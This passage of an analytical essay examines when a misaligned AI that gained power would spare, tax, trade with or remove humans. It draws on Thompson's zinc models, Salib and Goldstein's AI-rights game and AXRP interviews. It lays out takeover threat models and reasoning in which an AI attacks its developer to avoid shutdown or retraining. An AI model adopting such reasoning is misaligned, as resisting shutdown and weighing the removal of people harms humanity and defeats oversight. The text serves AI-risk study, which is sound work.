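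He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight wish to keep people alive, perhaps left over from its training. Other powerful beings, such as aliens it expected to meet, might also offer it something in exchange for sparing people. Trade would then save humanity, but humans would be the goods rather than traders. A reader of the notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, because an AI whose training had failed would be more likely to care about some distorted imitation of people than about people themselves.

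This disagreement matters more than whether sparing Earth would take a billionth or a trillionth of the AI's resources. If the AI has no reason to spare Earth, a smaller fraction doesn't help. Neither estimate has much evidence behind it, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative.

Greenblatt also gives reasons why slight concern might not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed like a large loss. Several AIs might be racing each other, and any that slowed down to protect people would lose a large part of its resources to its rivals. Or the AI might never act on such a minor priority. He thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that one of these problems would arise.

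The race is particularly troubling because Earth would be nearly all an AI had at first, even though it is a negligible share of what the AI might control in the distant future. A month's delay could barely reduce the total resources of the universe's AIs and still determine which of them ended up with the most.

People could also die in the takeover itself, or because the AI wanted to harm them. Overall, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. So someone can think that sparing Earth would require the AI to give up very little and still expect billions of deaths.

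### When a small risk is enough to keep the peace

If an AI has so little to gain from removing people, even a small risk of losing the fight could deter it from attacking. Suppose a deal would leave people a billionth of all resources and give the AI the rest. An attack could gain the AI only that billionth. If the AI had a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything in the attack, its expected loss would be a thousand times the possible gain. At one chance in a trillion, the gain would be larger by the same factor.

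A small risk therefore gives the least protection against the strongest AIs. Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that a weaker AI, which might defeat humanity but can't be confident of winning, also has less reason to fight, because its choice depends on how much it expects to get from cooperation compared with conflict.

How much the AI expects from cooperation depends on what people offer. People now control almost the whole economy and would be unlikely to give up all but a billionth of it. If they offered the AI 1 percent, and it cared only about its average share, it would do better to attack whenever it had more than a 1 percent chance of winning everything. An AI that already has nearly everything would give up little by sparing Earth, which makes peace attractive, but it may also have little left to fear from people.

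### Thompson's zinc game

The economist Henry Thompson argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that an AI could have selfish reasons to hold back. He is not the Thompson who responded to Restrepo's chapter. The AI in his example gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, but it needs zinc to make them, and people own the zinc.

He begins with a case in which governments can still punish the AI. The AI chooses whether to trade or steal, and if it steals, people decide whether to punish it, for example with a fine, a limit on its electricity or the loss of internet access. The AI likes unpunished theft best, then trade, then punished theft. It will trade if it expects people to punish theft, and they will do so only if punishment costs them less than leaving the theft unpunished. If an unpunished theft would cost people $6 million and punishing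 it would cost them $4 million, the AI trades, but if punishing it would cost them $8 million, the AI steals.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's proposal for repeated trade under contract also relies on this kind of enforcement. As long as people can take back what the AI steals and punish it, the AI will trade with them even if their labor is worth little to it and their land is worth far more.

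Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, but that equally strong rivals control other areas. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The AI can steal everything, or it can skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. Suppose stealing earns it 100 in the first period and 10 in each later period, while skimming earns 40 every time. It skims if:

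δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40

The discount factor δ measures how much the AI values a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values 100 in the next period as much as 90 now. In this example, the AI skims if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson assumes that stealing from people is more profitable than paying them, even when they have little left, so the AI never trades.

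The threat to leave works if the AI wants what people make, because they can take their skills and some equipment with them. But they can't take land or sunlight. If the AI wants those, people who flee give it what it would otherwise have had to fight for. The rival they flee to also has to feed and house them, and it has no selfish reason to do so if its own land is worth more than their work.

### A ruler who could do without subjects

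In Thompson's second extension, people have nowhere to go because one AI dominates everywhere. He borrows the economist Mancur Olson's theory that a secure dictator robs less than a passing bandit because the dictator expects to collect taxes for years. The AI can tax people lightly enough that they keep producing zinc, or steal everything and leave them with little reason to produce more. It refrains from stealing everything under the same condition as before, with taxing in place of skimming.

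Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition because it has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. It might even promise to limit its taxes if people would then produce enough extra zinc to make up for it. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI is short-sighted.

In the model, the AI cannot remove people and use their resources itself. Suppose it could. In the first period, the AI takes the same 100 but spends 200 on removing people. Afterwards, it earns a steady income from the land and energy those people used. The table shows the total value of each choice to the AI, with later payoffs discounted.

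| Discount factor (δ) | Tax at 40 per period | Steal | Remove people, then earn 20 per period | Remove people, then earn 60 per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | −80 | −40 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 140 | −20 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 80 | 440 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 1,880 | 5,840 |

If the resources earn only 20, Thompson's conclusion still holds, and every patient AI taxes people. If they earn 60, the AI steals when δ is below two-thirds, taxes when δ is between two-thirds and 0.875, and removes people when δ is higher. Patience protects people only when taxing them earns more than the resources they use would. Otherwise, a patient AI is more dangerous than an impatient one, because it will accept a large loss now to get the resources permanently.

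Thompson does give a reason to think people would be worth taxing. Like Smith, he expects the AI to leave some work to them because its computing power would be worth more elsewhere. This shows that the AI could collect some tax from people, but not that the tax would be more than the AI could earn from the land they occupy. Newman's objection about copying applies here too.

Thompson's model is most convincing for the early years of a superintelligence, when it might still depend on people to run mines, factories and power stations. Removing those people would stop its own supplies. As robots took over that work, the taxes it could collect would fall compared with what the resources could earn, and it might switch from taxing people to removing them without any change in its goals.

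Patience also affects advice about how to design AI. Some researchers suggest building AIs that care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that became powerful would steal instead of taxing. Greenblatt, by contrast, argues that most kinds of impatience would make an AI less interested in taking over and more willing to accept a deal. Both could be right, since a short-sighted AI might be less likely to seize power but worse to live under if it did.

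### Payment in advance

In Thompson's third extension, an AI has only one chance to take anything from people, perhaps because many AIs have uncertain claims to the same zinc. It has no future taxes to protect, so it will steal any surplus it finds. People can respond by producing only what they need to survive and offering to make more if the AI pays first. Thompson bases this on an economic model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

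He assumes that the AI would rather steal a large surplus than trade, rather trade than ignore people, and rather ignore them than take the little they need to live. If trade is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 8, it pays in advance as long as its discount factor is at least 0.8, so that 10 later is worth at least 8 now. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they stay at subsistence.

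The argument works because nobody can steal zinc that hasn't been produced yet, but land, sunlight and the ore in the ground already exist. Suppose the AI has a discount factor of 0.9, so that paying in advance is worth 9 to it, and that it can also seize people's land and energy. It still pays in advance if the net gain from seizing them is 5, but it takes them if the net gain is 20.

Thompson assumes that ignoring people is better for the AI than robbing them, arguing that it has more profitable uses for its time and energy than stealing next to nothing. That is reasonable if the only thing to steal is a small stock of zinc. But people who live at subsistence can still occupy a lot of land. Refusing to produce a surplus could even put them in more danger, because the AI would then lose less by removing them.

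Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm. But a bribe only works if people have something the AI wants. If it were about to block Earth's sunlight, they would have to offer it something worth more than the sunlight, which is as hard as selling Arnault a cookie for $77.

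### Surviving without being free

Even where Thompson's results hold, people may survive without doing well. He says that their welfare gets worse with each extension, although his own payoffs suggest otherwise. A patient AI that pays in advance gives people the highest payoff in that game, equal to what they get from ordinary trade, while an AI that taxes them leaves them with a loss. Payoffs in separate games may not be comparable, but people seem better off when they can make the AI pay before they work than when it rules them and takes part of whatever they make.

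An AI that skims or taxes gives people nothing in return. It leaves them enough to keep working, and if they became more productive, it could just take more. Thompson accepts that his argument applies equally to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract over time, and would avoid torture that reduced output. By the same reasoning, it would have no selfish motive to feed people too old or ill to work, unless letting them die made the others less productive.

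## Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's proposal to let AIs trade under law

Thompson's later models begin after an AI has become too strong for people to punish. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib (University of Houston) and philosopher Simon Goldstein (University of Hong Kong) consider an earlier period, when AIs are very roughly as capable as people and either side could lose a fight. They propose giving such AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides would gain more from trade than from war.

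### Why both sides would attack without rights

Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. Suppose 40 percent of an AI's goals match the company's, and 80 percent of a replacement's would. The company then has a strong reason to switch off or retrain the first AI, and the police and courts would side with the company if the AI resisted. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to attack the company first. It also has a reason to attack humanity as a whole, because other people would help the company. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would do little to deter it, since it already expects to be switched off or retrained.

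Salib and Goldstein describe this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the AI, 0 for humans |
| AI ignores humans | 0 for the AI, 5,000 for humans | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Against a peaceful opponent it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, and against an attacker it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order assumes that a fight would be destructive, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the game doesn't describe an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses or risk.

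A law against switching AIs off would be an unreliable solution. An AI would accept working for people only if it got more than the 1,000 it could expect from a fight, and people would have to keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If there were 5,000 to divide, giving 1,500 to the AI and 3,500 to people would satisfy both. But if a lone attack were worth 3,999, no division would satisfy both. People would also give something up by protecting AIs this way, so an AI would doubt that they would keep the law in force.

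### Many small trades

A peace treaty between people and AIs would not solve the problem either, because after a serious breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Courts can enforce smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI develops a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a side that takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing, so without contracts neither side trades and each gets 1. If the cheated side can sue, cheating brings in only 2, so both sides keep the bargain and each gets 3.

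The other two rights make contracts worth having. Without property rights, an AI could not keep what it earned. Without the right to sue for damage, it would have to accept any terms offered by someone who threatened to destroy it.

Each trade earns a side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a lone attack, but the two sides can trade many times and attack only once. After 1,667 trades, or about four and a half years at one trade a day, each side has earned 5,001. If trade can continue indefinitely, the total gains have no limit, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would do best to keep trading.

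In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attack sets the attacker's total at 5,000, no matter how much it has already earned. A real attacker would probably keep most of its earlier earnings, so it would compare the attack only with the trades still to come. This makes no difference while every trade is worth 3 and trade never ends, but it matters a great deal if trades become less valuable or might stop.

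The model also has the same weakness as Thompson's argument, because it compares a continuing income from trade with a single prize from seizure. If the AI could use what it seized to earn 4 in the time it takes to earn 3 by trading, the total from trade would never catch up.

Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomized trial in which Israelis given the opportunity to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but an AI might be able to replace human workers cheaply, and neither side in these conflicts could do that with the other's workers.

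### Why mutual attack is still possible

Once contracts are possible, the game has these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the AI, 0 for humans |
| AI trades | 0 for the AI, 5,000 for humans | more than 5,000 each |

Peaceful trade is now an equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so fear alone could start a war both sides would rather avoid.

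Salib and Goldstein recognize this and argue that standard criteria for choosing between equilibria favor trade because its payoff is so much larger. Under one of these criteria, risk dominance, a player chooses the action with the higher average payoff, assuming the other is equally likely to attack or trade. Attacking is then worth 3,000 on average, and trading is worth half the total value of trade, so the criterion favors trade only if the total is above 6,000, which takes more than 2,000 trades. If the total were 5,001, trading would be the better choice only if a side were more than 99.9 percent sure that the other would keep the peace.

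Law could provide some of that confidence. By granting AIs rights, people would show that they expected to gain from peace, and each contract that both sides honored would build trust. People would also have a selfish reason to keep these rights, since repealing them would mean losing the benefits of trade. That makes contract rights more believable than a promise not to switch AIs off, but only while people expect the trade to be worthwhile.

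### The lawyer and the prime numbers

People therefore need to keep having something to sell. An AI might first buy computers or other resources from them, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would protect people only until the AI had bought what it wanted. For the protection to continue, the AI would need a reason to buy their labor.

To show why an AI might have a reason to trade with humans, Salib and Goldstein describe a tax lawyer, Alice, who bills her clients $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but would give up $500 in fees. Betty, a tax preparer, takes an hour and charges $300. Hiring Betty saves Alice $200, even though Alice is twice as fast.

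They then imagine an AI that wants above all to find prime numbers. It is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own servers. But whenever it uses computing power to steer a maintenance robot, it gives up primes it could have found. It might do better to have people look after the servers in exchange for something it can produce with little effort, perhaps a vaccine formula. There are infinitely many primes, so it will always have a better use for its computing power than maintenance.

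Salib and Goldstein say that because an AI, unlike Alice, can copy itself, something other than time must limit how much it can do. If the limit is energy, which people also need, the AI's best choice is to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If the limit is computer chips, the AI can hire people and pay them in things it has plenty of, including energy.

Like Smith's argument, the example therefore works only if AI labor stays scarce for a reason that doesn't also make people expensive to support. Because there are infinitely many primes, the AI can always use another chip to search for them, but it could still make one for the maintenance robot. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight, because AIs could soon outnumber people. Such a rule would also help keep AI labor scarce, if people could enforce it.

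Salib and Goldstein expect more powerful AIs to overcome some of the shortages that would bring them into conflict with people, for example by developing fusion power. But they say that an AI with no shortages would have no reason to trade. The same progress could make people both less of an obstacle to an AI and less useful to it.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that a more capable AI can gain more from each bargain, because its time is worth more. But this may not protect people. Suppose an AI finds 100 primes per chip-hour (an hour's use of one chip) and needs two chip-hours for a day's maintenance. Suppose it could also seize enough of people's computers to gain ten chip-hours a day.

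| | Chip-hours a technician saves per day | Extra primes from the technician's work, before pay | Extra primes from the seized computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 200 | 1,000 |
| AI ten times better at finding primes | 2 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| AI ten times better at maintenance | 0.2 | 20 | 1,000 |
| AI ten times better at both | 0.2 | 200 | 10,000 |

When the AI gets better at finding primes, the technician's work becomes more valuable, as Salib and Goldstein say. But the computers become more valuable by the same factor, so the AI has no more reason to trade than before. If the AI instead gets better at maintenance, the technician's work becomes less valuable compared with the computers.

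In episode 44 of his AI safety podcast AXRP, released in June 2025, Filan asked Salib about two familiar problems: wages might fall below subsistence, and some jobs might take more effort to explain than to do. Salib agreed that either could happen. Salib and Goldstein's game leaves out both problems by assuming that people gain 3 from every trade.

### When each trade is worth less than the last

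Salib and Goldstein don't calculate what happens if the gains from trade shrink, but their payoffs make this easy to work out. Suppose the first trade is worth 3 to each side, and each later trade is worth a fraction s less than the one before. After n trades, all the remaining trades together are worth:

3 × (1 − s)^n / s

If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the last, even an endless series of trades totals only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from a lone attack. If the decline is 0.01 percent, the total is 30,000, so trade looks far better than war at first. But after about 17,900 trades, all the remaining ones together are worth less than 5,000.

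The horizon of cooperation is how long each side expects continued trade to be worth more than an attack. At one trade a day, the horizon is about 49 years in the second case, while the first case has no horizon. The dividing line between the two cases is a decline of 0.06 percent per trade, or about 20 percent a year.

AI progress could easily cause a faster decline than that. If the AI in the reports and repairs example doubled its speed at both tasks every year, the value of a daily trade, relative to the electricity the AI could seize, would fall by about 0.19 percent each day. If the first trade was worth 3, all of them together would be worth only about 1,600.

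Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, saying that it would generally just increase the number of trades needed to make peace the AI's better option. That is true only if the AI is patient enough. Discounting affects the starting total in the same way as shrinking gains, so if the AI discounts each trade by more than 0.06 percent relative to the one before, no number of trades adds up to 5,000. An AI that values a payoff a year from now 5 percent less than the same payoff today would value daily trades at about 21,300 in total and weekly trades at about 3,000.

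Shrinking gains and discounting can also combine, as in the third row of this table:

| Fall in value per trade | Discount per trade | Value of all trades at the start | Trades before the rest are worth less than 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | unlimited | this never happens |
| 0.01% | none | 30,000 | 17,900 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 10,000 | 6,900 |
| 0.1% | none | 3,000 | none |

As trade loses value, suspicion also becomes more dangerous. In the second row, a side that expects to earn 30,000 should keep the peace if it thinks there is at least a 4 percent chance that the other will too. That minimum rises to 17 percent after about 11,000 trades, when 10,000 is left to earn, and to 50 percent after 16,100 trades, when 6,000 is left. A war could therefore break out long before the value of the remaining trades fell below 5,000.

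### If both sides can see the end coming

The horizon of 17,900 trades is also based on the assumption that neither side considers what the other will do when the trades run out. Game theorists analyze such situations by backward induction, working out the last move first and then reasoning back to the present.

After 17,900 trades, the remaining trades are worth less than 5,000, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. One trade earlier, each side knows this is about to happen. If it trades, it gains about half a point and then 1,000 from the war. If it attacks while the other is still trading, it gets 5,000. Both therefore attack one trade earlier. But both can foresee that too, so they would attack a trade before that, and so on back to the first trade. They fight at once and get 1,000 each, although they could first have made trades worth 25,000 to each of them.

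Salib and Goldstein note that their peaceful equilibrium requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. In the podcast episode, Filan argued that the two sides might foresee an end because AIs are easier to improve than people. Both could expect AIs to become strong enough to take everything, so people would want to strike before that happened, and AIs would want to strike before people did. Salib conceded that if both sides could predict a date in the near future when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would reason backward from it and fight now. He said people should be "medium worried" about this.

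People could have reason to fight early even if war would harm everyone. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40 percent. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will later rise to 90 percent. It could then expect 72 percent from a war, so it would reject any peaceful division that gave people more than 28 percent. People would do better to fight now for an expected 40 percent, unless trade made the total at least 43 percent larger in the meantime. Salib and Goldstein say trade can remove this reason to fight because it creates wealth, but it would have to create enough before the balance of power shifted.

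### Salib's two replies

Salib's first reply is that the end date is uncertain, so nobody can reason backward from a known last trade. He told Filan that an end two million years away might be irrelevant, and that people, companies and countries usually act as if cooperation could continue indefinitely.

The game can be used to estimate how much uncertainty is needed to keep the peace. Suppose each trade is worth 3 and has the same chance of being the last, after which both sides attack and get 1,000 each. Trading is worth more than a lone attack if that chance is below 1 in 1,333. At one trade a day, the end has to be more than about 3.7 years away on average. That is not very long, so uncertainty about the end could well keep the peace for a while.

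But both sides have to keep expecting trade to last at least 3.7 more years. Salib and Goldstein expect people to learn from prices which kinds of work AIs want. If those prices kept falling, both sides would also learn that trade was about to stop being profitable. Each new AI model would provide further evidence. If both sides could predict when the expected time remaining would fall below 3.7 years, they could reason backward from that date instead.

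The reply also seems to make it useful not to know how long people's comparative advantage would last, and Filan asked whether people should avoid finding out. Salib briefly considered this, but thought it was probably better to know more about the future in order to shape it. People could hardly rely on ignorance anyway, since a more capable AI might well be better than they are at forecasting.

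Salib's second reply is that early trade can build laws that shape what happens later. An AI with no rights has nothing to lose by breaking the law, while one with property and contracts can be fined or banned from trading. People could therefore attach conditions to its rights. Salib suggested requiring the first AGI to comply with rules that slow AI progress without stopping it. The AI might agree if it preferred a safer income to the chance of a larger one.

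Salib and Goldstein give other examples of such conditions. The law could forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, or from getting better at tasks that people still do best. It could also stop them from investing in weapons or political influence and make them keep records of how they use computing power. Because a violation might not yet have harmed anyone, courts would base penalties on how far it moved the AI toward becoming uncontrollable.

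If such laws slowed the fall in gains from 0.1 to 0.01 percent per trade, the total value of trade would rise from 3,000 to 30,000. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. Suppose this reduced the value of a lone attack from 5,000 to 2,000. If gains still fell by 0.1 percent per trade, trade would be worth more than an attack at first, but only for about 400 trades. Slowing the decline to 0.01 percent would protect people for much longer.

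Fines and trading bans deter an AI only while it would rather obey a court than fight it. Much of the law's power would therefore come from the value of future trade, and would weaken if that value fell. The limits would also have to apply to human companies, which could build more capable AIs even if every existing AI obeyed. And an AI might refuse the conditions, which Salib says would bring back the original prisoner's dilemma.

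Giving AIs rights could even make the eventual war worse for people. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI might use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed to trade or feared a fight. They answer that war would have happened anyway without rights, so in their model rights can at worst delay it. But the delay would leave people with no chance of winning a war they might have won earlier.

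The second reply is still stronger, because it gives people a way to postpone the end of profitable trade, while the first works only if nobody can predict that end. The second reply is most convincing if people set the limits early, while they can still enforce them, and use the added time to find some protection that doesn't depend on their labor.

### Property rights without human labor

One such protection might be the AIs' own interest in secure property. In *48*, a later AXRP episode, Filan (2026) interviewed Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. Assadi also wants AIs to have property rights, but he doesn't assume they will want to hire people. He thinks people could live on income from land and shares after AIs had taken over all the work, and that AIs would leave that property alone because seizing it would make their own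 less secure.

He compares this to Alaska's position. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and divide up Alaska's property, which he values at about $1 trillion. He argues that they don't because everyone else would then fear being next and have less reason to work or invest. He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80 percent.

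In Salib and Goldstein's game, this would make an attack less valuable even if people were not useful. When human labor stopped being worth buying, that would no longer be a reason to attack, so there would be no end date to reason backward from.

Filan objected that AIs could take property from owners who produced nothing and spare those who still did useful work. Assadi replied that each kind of AI could expect newer ones to make it obsolete, and would not want a rule that let others rob the obsolete. He also asked why people couldn't have upgrades too, if AIs expected upgrades to keep them useful. Filan thought AIs would probably be easier to upgrade because their developers can record their training data and examine their internal workings.

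Assadi's argument is plausible if there are many AIs of different abilities and each expects to own property after it stops being useful. It gives a single dominant AI little reason for restraint, since that AI has no stronger one to fear. Even many AIs could agree to exclude only humans from property protections. European settlers took Native Americans' land while continuing to respect one another's property.
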